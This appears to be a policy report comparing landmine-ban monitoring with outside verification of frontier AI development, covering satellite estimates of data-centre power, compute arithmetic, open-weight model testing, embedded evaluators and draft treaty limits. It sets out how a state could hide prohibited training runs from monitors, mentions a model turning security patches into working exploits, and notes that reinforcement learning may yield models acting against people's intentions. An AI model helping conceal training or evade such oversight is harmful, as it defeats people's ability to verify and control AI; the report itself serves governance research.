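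A separate agreement, the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, restricts how states use mines without banning them all. Its parties include India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, so it may explain some of the restraint among countries outside the ban. Russia has still used mines on a vast scale. The protocol and the ban both grew out of concern about civilian casualties, which makes their separate effects difficult to measure.

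Embarrassment and military need probably worked together. Modest embarrassment may be enough to make a government give up a weapon its generals place little value on, but it counts for much less when the government expects an invasion. Some deterrence must also go unrecorded, because the editors have nothing to report when a government quietly decides against using mines.

### The states that left

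Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. Less than two weeks later, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern flank. Finland followed on 1 April, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat.

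Military advice did not clearly require withdrawal. Latvia's armed forces had assessed the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving. In December 2024, three months before the joint recommendation, the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave. The ministers may have known more about the threat by then, or they may have wanted to send Russia a political signal. Governments can abandon a ban that has lost political support even when their commanders think they can manage without the weapon.

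The reaction from other parties was modest. At least 22 expressed concern, as did the group of African states, the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross. The ICBL delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures, and 101 Nobel laureates warned of a growing danger to civilians from mines and cluster munitions. None of the five governments reversed its decision to withdraw. Human Rights Watch asked governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals. The final report of the December 2025 meeting expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called too weak.

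The withdrawals show that a government's speeches and votes are weak evidence of its future conduct. All five countries had regularly attended the treaty's meetings, condemned Russia's mines and supported the yearly UN resolution in favour of the ban. Finland and its Nordic neighbours reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty in October 2024, six months before Finland announced that it would leave. The resolution received 173 votes in December 2024, up from 142 in 1997.

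A country's vote for the resolution may not reflect the policy of those who control its army. The ICBL points out that Myanmar has supported the resolution since 2022 while its army lays mines, but Myanmar's ambassador represents the government that the army overthrew.

More countries may produce antipersonnel mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will start. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the Biden administration's landmine policy, which had led the editors to take the United States off their list of producers. With these four countries, the number of producers would rise from 12 in 2025 to 16, the same as in 1999.

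States are joining the ban as well as leaving it. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined since early 2025, after more than seven years without a new party, and the treaty now has 162 parties. Lebanon joined even though its region was at war. But Tonga and the Marshall Islands say they have no stockpiles, while one of the five departing states had considered mines essential to its defence during the treaty negotiations.

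### When detection is not the problem

A monitor can fail to find a violation, or it can find one and fail to change anything. These failures need different remedies.

| Case | What outsiders knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American mines for Ukraine | Both governments announced the transfer | The United States announced a second one 12 days later |
| Withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty | Five governments gave months of notice | All five left |
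| Myanmar's army | The Monitor had named it every year since 1999 | It laid more mines after the 2021 coup |
| Thai-Cambodian border | Someone had laid mines, but it was unclear who | Cambodia denied responsibility |
| Mines that appeared in Sudan and Yemen | Somebody had probably supplied them | No supplier had to answer for it |

In the first three cases, the reports failed to deter governments. Ukraine's president publicly thanked the United States for the "essential mines", so a more detailed finding would hardly have embarrassed him. Inspectors could have established how many mines the United States sent, but that would not have made either government want to stop. Changing their minds would have required allies willing to penalize the transfer, for example by withholding other support.

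The last two cases are mainly failures of detection. On the Thai-Cambodian border, investigators with access to both armies might have identified who laid the mines. In Sudan and Yemen, investigators with access to export records could have checked factory markings against them. Better evidence might not have changed anyone's conduct, but without it other governments did not know whom to press.

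## What can outsiders see of frontier AI development?

The landmine and cluster munition monitors work mostly from physical remains, but a frontier AI model is a large computer file. The best physical evidence of a model comes from the data centers where developers train it. Outsiders get more evidence if the developers release the model, but they can see very little between training and release.

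### From chips to a released model

A developer first buys or rents specialised chips, which sit in data centres. In a training run, thousands of these chips process text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Training compute is the total number of calculations in the run. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it. Customers can use a closed model only through computers that the developer controls. If the developer publishes the weights, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it.

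Outsiders can track AI chips in aggregate. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes open data on the industry, uses company accounts and analysts' figures to estimate how many AI chips the main manufacturers have sold. The world total exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI also uses customs and domestic production data to estimate which countries have the chips (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). These totals show roughly how much AI a country could train or run, but not which buildings the chips are in, and customs records probably miss smuggled chips.

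Outsiders can see almost nothing of a training run, because a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is running models for customers. Testing happens on the developer's own computers, so outsiders learn about it only from what the company publishes or what leaks. The main things they can monitor are therefore the buildings and the released models.

### Finding and measuring a data centre

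AI chips turn a great deal of electricity into heat in a small space. A standard rack of recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, so large AI sites usually need rows of cooling equipment outdoors. Thousands of people may also help build one site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* therefore rejects the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, because a project this big would be much harder to hide today.

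Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a lead from a company announcement, the press or social media. Epoch's *Methodology* describes how they found an Amazon site in Mississippi when they knew only the county. They searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the design of the buildings there from an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

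AI data centres are much harder to find without a lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that many may look too generic for analysts to find from images alone. The Ban Monitor uses the same organisation's warhead estimates, although the study's author had also worked on Epoch's database.

Once they have the location, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they have worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. They then calculate the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, which they call IT power:

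IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. In the United States, diesel generators also need air quality permits, which often give the number and size of the generators. Those usually indicate how much power the site needs, though less reliably at the largest sites, where backup may cover only part of the load.

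Epoch AI estimates that its power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling method's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This is a good result, but the test was not fully independent because they had adjusted the method to fit some of the reference figures. They have also made larger mistakes, such as confusing one type of cooling equipment with another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which led to an estimate of 1,500 MW, unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of chips but shows no obvious cooling fans from above.

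Outsiders can also use satellite images to check companies' claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company, announced that the steel structures of its new site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion around August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

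Monitoring had more effect in Memphis, Tennessee. The AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. By April 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints the company began to dismantle the extra ones, and an image from October showed only 12. The monitoring probably worked because American law limited the number of turbines, though no such limit applied to the chips in the data centre.

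### How much of the world the data covers

Epoch's database grew from little more than a dozen sites at its launch in November 2025 to 96 by December 2026, with a combined IT power of 15,100 MW (Epoch AI). Epoch estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate, based on chip sales. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10 to 20 percent of the capacity of AI supercomputers in March 2025.

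Much of the missing capacity may be in smaller sites. The researchers mainly cover data centres that started operating in 2024 or later, and they prioritise the largest. They acknowledge that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

Coverage of China is poor. Only three of the sites in the database were Chinese when it had 86 in total, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch's own data on chip ownership puts China's share of world AI computing at around 11 percent, measured by power (Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*). Counting sites is a crude measure of coverage, since one large site can outweigh many small ones. But the database had only three Chinese sites even though the researchers deliberately accept smaller sites outside the United States.

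Satellites can photograph sites in China as easily as sites in Tennessee, but the group also depends heavily on permits, which many countries do not publish online. For some Chinese projects, the best available evidence is a press report. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. The report relied on unnamed people, who also said that DeepSeek intended to use the chips to run its models for customers and had no current plans to train on them. Satellite images might eventually confirm that the building exists, but not what it is used for.

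### One Chinese site in numbers

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of the Chinese sites that outsiders know best. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* explains how the researchers judged when each building began operating. In August 2026 they counted a third building as operational because it looked complete and some of its fans had coloured smears around them. Spinning blades leave these smears when a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. At another building they relied on the fans and on cars parked outside. They also used a September announcement by the local government that a further building had completed its acceptance filing.

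Their estimate of the site's power can be turned into a rough limit on what Huawei could train there in three months:

1. **Power.** The computing equipment can draw about 170 MW.
2. **Chips.** The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power per chip and by an overhead for the rest of the equipment. Epoch AI uses an overhead of 1.74 for chips that Nvidia does not make. If each Huawei chip draws 900 watts, which is only an assumption, the site has 170,000,000 ÷ (900 × 1.74), or about 109,000 chips.
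3. **Speed.** The group estimates that all the chips together can do at most 1.6 × 10²⁰ calculations a second, using the 8-bit numbers common in training. That equals 81,000 H100s.
4. **Training compute.** This is speed × time × utilisation, the share of the maximum speed that the chips actually reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, and 1.6 × 10²⁰ × 7.8 million × 0.4 gives about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

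That is about as much as xAI used to train Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025. Epoch AI (2026) also puts Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels the figure speculative.

The result for Horinger could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the total could be anywhere from 3.6 to 7 × 10²⁶. If the chips had to train with 16-bit numbers, which usually halves their speed, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁶. The researchers also reduced their estimate because reports indicated that only about 76 percent of the racks in the area were in use. They cannot see the racks, and if all of them were in use, the site would have about a third more computing power.

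The type of chip matters even more, as a comparison with two American sites shows.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | Watts per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2,100 |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. If Huawei had secretly filled it with chips like those in Colossus 2, its 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000, and the building might look no different from outside. The researchers infer the type of chip mainly from who owns the site and what that company could have obtained at the time. This is usually sensible, but it would be least reliable for a state that was smuggling chips.

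Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known site (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). This suggests that Huawei is far behind in building single large sites. It is weaker evidence about China as a whole, because most of the country's capacity is elsewhere.

### What a released model reveals

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Researchers can measure its capabilities, remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them, and publish the results even if the developer objects. Nothing in the landmine or nuclear fields is quite as open, because governments do not give outsiders their weapons to examine.

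The tests can uncover serious dangers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch gave the model security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

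Closed models are harder to test. Outsiders can pay to use them, but the company sets the terms and can refuse a customer or change the model. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Others are closed only for a while. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November.

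Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model at the start of December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with publicly available closed models on a common index of test scores. The first closed model to reach Kimi's score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which did so 93 days before 3 December, so Kimi was about three months behind.

The three-month figure depends partly on the date of the comparison, so it does not mean that Moonshot needed three months to catch up with Anthropic. The gap was 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first use Kimi, and 64 days when Moonshot released the weights. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

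The gap is wider in cybersecurity. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available, so the gap may have narrowed since. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap using different tests on older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for leading open models through most of 2025.

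These estimates compare the dates on which companies released models, so they do not measure what a state keeps private. A company may have had a model for months before releasing it, as Raschka notes about his own figures. A released model therefore shows only the least that its developer can do. The real gap is larger than three months if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if Chinese companies hold theirs back for longer. A government laboratory that released nothing would not affect the estimates.

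Open weights also help outsiders estimate training compute. A common rule multiplies the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces in its training data, and then by six. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time, and the company said it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion pieces of text. The rule gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, the same as the figure in Epoch AI's table. Anyone can check how many weights the model uses by examining them, but can't directly confirm Alibaba's figure for the training data that way. The same table has no compute estimate for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

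### Grading the developers

Some groups also grade how carefully companies develop their models, which is closer to what the Ban Monitor does with states. The best known example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For its 2025 editions, a panel of independent experts graded American and Chinese companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The panel used public documents and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire, which some companies did not complete.

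This makes a low grade hard to interpret. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing may look much like one that does no testing. The problem is probably worse for Chinese companies. The institute noted in its summer 2025 edition that the index rewards voluntary self-governance and openness, which are less established in Chinese business culture. The same edition gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Those grades are good evidence that the two companies had published little about safety, but weaker evidence of what they did internally.

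Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, has produced detailed reports on Chinese AI policy, safety research and company practice. In late 2025 it began publishing results from testing Chinese and Western models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. These tests examine the models themselves, so they don't depend on developers answering questionnaires. Concordia can also read Chinese documents and talk to Chinese researchers more easily than a foreign group can. But an organisation that depends on good relations in China may find it harder to criticise companies or officials there.

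Both groups concentrate on companies with public products. Neither could grade a military laboratory with no published policies and no released model. The weapons monitors have some evidence even about governments that tell them nothing. One example is the unexploded North Korean munition found in Ukraine.

### Access by consent

A few evaluators now work inside companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

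OpenAI made a broader but more restricted arrangement a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People with this kind of access could see much that satellites and released models do not show, including unreleased models, internal test results and how the company uses its own AI systems. They could find out whether a company had skipped a safety test, while outsiders compiling a scorecard could only note that it had published no results. But an evaluator with an agreed scope may never see what lies outside it. The law requires a bank to admit its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator who expects to need the company's permission again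 next year also has some reason to be tactful. The right to publish without a company veto reduces this problem, since readers would notice if the reports stopped.

There is no public sign that any Chinese developer has accepted embedded evaluators from an independent group, and no government appears to have opened a secret or military AI project to such a group. AISI, which is part of the British government, can test other developers' models, but it does not give the public an independent view of what Britain's armed forces or intelligence services are developing.

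### What a secret project would need

A project's size mostly determines how easily a state could hide it. By the earlier calculation, a training run like Grok 4's would occupy the whole of Horinger for three months. A state would find it difficult to build such a site from scratch unnoticed, particularly because the cooling equipment has to release its heat outdoors. It could spread the work over several smaller sites, but connecting them would raise the cost and make failures more likely.

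Better methods can greatly reduce the compute that a training run needs. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model, in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about one eighty-sixth of the estimate for Grok 4. Yet Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's general index and Grok scored 147. The comparison is rough because the compute estimate for Grok is speculative and the two estimates may not include the same stages of training. Even so, it suggests that a developer can match a six-month-old model with a small fraction of the compute.

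Horinger could do that many calculations in about 25 hours. About 940 H100 equivalents could do them in three months at the same 40 percent utilisation. With chips as inefficient as Huawei's, this would take about 2 MW, or 4 MW with 16-bit numbers. That is far below the 50 to 100 MW at which satellite analysts start to get clear results, and the equipment could fit inside an existing building. A real project would need more, because researchers also run experiments and some training runs fail. A model at the level of Kimi K2.5 would also be well behind the best models of December 2026, and frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year.

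Satellites cannot detect training methods. If a state laboratory secretly found a way to train models with much less computing power, outsiders who judged its abilities by its chips would underestimate them.

A government might not need to build anything, because it could take over part of a commercial data centre. If it did so for three months, the fans would keep turning and the satellite images would probably look the same as before. Epoch's researchers often cannot tell who is using the chips even at sites they know well, because cloud companies rent them out under secret contracts.

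## Could an independent monitor track AI development in a state outside a treaty?

How much an outside monitor needs to see depends on what a treaty forbids. No treaty limits frontier AI development yet, but researchers have drafted possible rules in enough detail to work out what a monitor would have to find.

### A draft ban and its official checks

One of the strictest drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits are:

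- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody may put more than 10²³ calculations into further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
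- Governments must ban or supervise research that would make AI generally more capable or the agreement harder to verify.

The ban applies to training above a low threshold of computation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times as many calculations as the threshold, and that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as many. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because methods improve every year, so the same number of calculations produces a more capable model. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

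Parties to the agreement would update a register of their chips every 90 days, and inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. A party would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the agreement's Executive Council calling for one, while the Mine Ban Treaty's procedure can take 59 days. However, the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it.

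A non-party would not have to register anything or admit anyone. The coalition would refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. The draft encourages but does not require parties to look for dangerous AI work in non-parties. A party with "credible evidence" of such work could sabotage or bomb the chips, but only after sanctions and other pressure had failed.

### What the proposals expect from outside evidence

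Under this draft, the coalition's technical staff would depend mainly on intelligence that governments chose to share. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100 equivalents. They rate satellite and aerial images as very useful at that size, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. Other ways to locate chips include open-source research, sales records and electricity data. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16 H100s.

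Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set an easier target. They wanted to verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A government would have to prove four things:

1. The models it declares, and their outputs, came from the training and use it describes.
2. Those models, and their data and code, meet the rules.
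3. It has accounted for everything its known data centres do.
4. It has no undeclared data centres or other large collections of chips.

They proposed six largely independent ways to check these claims. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They concluded that each could eventually work alone, but that most of the technology needs much more development. They treated satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

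A state outside the treaty declares nothing, so a civil-society monitor could work only on the fourth claim. It could take reports from whistleblowers and talk to former staff, but it would have no spies and no devices in the data centres. It could also test released models, though Baker and colleagues warn that checking public products would miss anything a developer kept private.

The two teams disagree about whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect governments to adopt such an agreement only once fear of AI is widespread, in which case some insiders would probably speak up. That argument is weaker for a state outside the treaty, whose government is probably less afraid of AI and whose engineers may believe they are protecting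 their country. But frontier projects involve many people, and only one of them has to talk. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model listed 199 authors.

### How AI differs from mines, cluster munitions and warheads

| | Mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear warheads | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Mines in the ground | Duds, containers, craters | Silos, submarines, depots | Data centres, released models |
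| Victims and witnesses | Many | Many | Few outside the armed forces | Staff and builders, usually no victims of training |
| Number of sites | Too many to count | Thousands of strike sites | Hundreds of silos and bases | About 100 known large sites, many unknown smaller ones |
| Speed of change | Slow, except in war | Slow, except in war | Slow | Very fast |
| Risk to local researchers | High near fighting and in closed states | Similar to mines | High | Probably high in closed states |
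| Harm from one missed violation | Mostly local | Mostly local | Possibly enormous | Disputed, possibly enormous |

Tracking AI development is most like tracking nuclear warheads, because in both cases the buildings are large but their contents are secret. A nuclear analyst can reasonably estimate the number of warheads on a submarine by counting its launch tubes. But an analyst who counts a country's AI chips can only tell what it could train, and would need other evidence to know what it has trained.

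A monitor's biggest handicap may be that training an AI model doesn't usually hurt anyone. Many findings on mines and cluster munitions begin with an injured farmer or a damaged street, which shows researchers where to look. If a model later caused harm, investigators would first see the effects of its use and might never find out where or how its developer trained it.

A yearly report would also be too slow. An event from early 2024 could wait almost two years to appear in the Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition. In that time, the largest training runs would become about twenty times larger if they kept growing fivefold a year. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a training run on 1,000 H100s would exceed the proposed ban's compute limit in less than 12 days. An AI monitor would have to update its data continuously, as Epoch AI already does for data centres, and use the yearly report for its judgements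 on each country.

The people who supply the evidence would take serious risks. Mordechai Vanunu, who leaked the photographs of Israel's nuclear programme, spent 18 years in prison. A closed state could easily treat the location or use of its AI chips as a military secret. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers whistleblowers asylum and safe travel for their families, which no charity can provide. Baker and colleagues also envisage non-public reporting. A monitor exists to publish, but it might have to withhold its best evidence, because if only a few dozen people know about a project, publishing a detail may identify the source.

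Severe penalties would make such monitoring even harder. An official in Myanmar, which had not joined the mine treaty, risked little by telling the Landmine Monitor about the army's mines. A government that expected sanctions or air strikes would have a much stronger reason to say nothing.

How much a missed violation matters depends on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. A secret breach of the mine ban would endanger few other countries. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence, built anywhere, about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. They expect it to lead to human extinction and note that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10 percent. If they are right, a monitor that catches nine projects out of ten would be inadequate. Someone who thinks the main danger is a gradual loss of military or economic balance could accept a monitor that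 misses more projects.

### How many chips could go unseen?

Suppose a state outside the treaty has one million AI chips, each as powerful as an H100. That is about 7 percent of the world total in January 2026, and probably close to what China had. China's share was larger when measured by electrical power, but that was partly because it used less efficient chips. A monitor estimates that it can account for 80 percent of the state's chips, plus or minus 15 percentage points.

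unseen chips = total chips × (1 − coverage)

With coverage of 95 percent, 50,000 chips are unseen. With 65 percent, the number is 350,000. The middle estimate is 200,000.

The next step is to compare this gap with the number of chips that a prohibited training run would need:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 8-bit numbers. The table assumes 40 percent utilisation, as in the estimate for Horinger, and a run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds). "Coverage needed" is the share of the million chips that the monitor must account for so that the remaining chips are too few for the run.

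| Size of training run | Chips needed | Coverage needed | Could 50,000 to 350,000 unseen chips do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the proposed ban | 160 | 99.98% | Yes, at least 300 times over |
| 5.8 × 10²⁴, like Kimi K2.5 | 940 | 99.9% | Yes, at least 50 times over |
| 5 × 10²⁶, like Grok 4 | 81,000 | 92% | Only if the gap is towards the larger end |
| 5 × 10²⁷, a rough guess for the largest runs in late 2026 | 810,000 | 19% | No |

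The last row assumes that the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, which makes them about ten times bigger.

An outside monitor could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run by counting chips. Even if it accounted for 99 percent of a million chips, the remaining 10,000 could do about 60 runs of that size at once. One run needs only 160 chips, far fewer than satellites can find. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

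The monitor could not rule out a training run like Grok 4's. With the smallest gap in coverage, 50,000 chips, the run would take almost five months, while the largest gap could support four such runs at once. To rule out a 90-day run, the monitor would have to be confident that it had covered at least 92 percent of the chips. With a margin of error of 15 points, even an estimate of 100 percent would be too low. The monitor would need an estimate of about 96 percent, with a margin of 4 points. If the state could wait six months, it would need half as many chips, and the minimum coverage needed to rule out a run would rise to 96 percent.

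The monitor would be best at ruling out the very largest training runs. Even 350,000 unseen chips would need about seven months for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The monitor could therefore say with some confidence that the country had not secretly matched the world's biggest projects in the past few months, provided it also knew what the visible chips were doing.

That condition is difficult to meet. The calculation assumes that every chip the monitor has located is doing something permitted, but outsiders often cannot tell. Baker and colleagues describe the step from finding a data centre to determining its use as a large leap. If the monitor has located 800,000 chips, 80 percent of the total, but cannot tell what they are doing, it cannot rule out prohibited use of any of them.

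A monitor could also overestimate secret development. Most unlocated chips probably belong to universities and ordinary companies, are spread across many buildings, and do routine work. If nobody has located 200,000 chips, it would be wrong to report a secret project of that size.

The assumed coverage is also generous. Epoch AI estimates its worldwide coverage at 30 to 79 percent, and its coverage of China is worse than average. Applied to this country, that range would leave between 210,000 and 700,000 chips undetected. A government that concealed a project would lower the true coverage further, possibly without the monitor noticing.

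The share of chips the monitor must account for would also rise over time. Scher and colleagues cite research that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a model as capable as Grok 4 would need 27,000 chips after one year and 9,000 after two, down from 81,000. To rule out such a model, the monitor would have to account for 97 percent of the chips after one year and 99 percent after two. This is the main reason their draft restricts research as well as chips, but a state outside the treaty would be free to continue that research.

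Some violations would be much easier to find, because a state outside the treaty might not bother to hide them. Alibaba's own figures for Qwen3-235B, for example, put its training at almost five times the proposed limit. The Ban Monitor has a similar advantage, because most nuclear-armed states openly say they have the weapons.

### Rules that leave traces outside

A treaty would be much easier to monitor if it limited things that outsiders can see. The simplest limit would be a cap on the electrical power of a single AI site. Estimates of a large site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so researchers could be fairly sure that a 300 MW site had broken a 100 MW limit, but not that a 120 MW site had. A cap on a country's total chips would be harder to check, but sales and customs records would give some evidence.

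An independent monitor can see a data center but has to infer whether the training inside exceeds a compute limit. A ban on research is even harder to monitor, because an outsider can read only what researchers publish.

However, limits that are easier to check from outside may match the danger less closely. A cap on data centres' power use would also restrict those that only run existing models for customers, and it would miss a small, efficient training run.

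In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a yardstick that is almost invisible from outside. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each piece that could come next. The score depends on p, the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next:

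log-perplexity = average of −log(p)

Lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one half would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, called for labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up.

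To calculate the score, a tester needs the probabilities that the model gives to a chosen text and an early version of the model from the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Customers of a closed model normally get only the finished version. Published weights can solve this problem, and Ivanov used them in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* to compare models by this score without needing their developers' help. But an independent monitor could not score a model that a state kept secret.

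Even if a monitor has access, perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per piece. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test. They worry more that companies could game the measure, and auditors might have to read the training code and data to catch this. They support Pachocki's proposal as a first step but note that he doesn't say who would judge compliance.

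Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

- **Missed progress.** Perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same score, yet Anthropic rated their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but rated lower, at 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the less capable model first.
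- **Gaming.** A developer could make its score look worse at almost no cost without making the model any weaker.
- **A push towards riskier training.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

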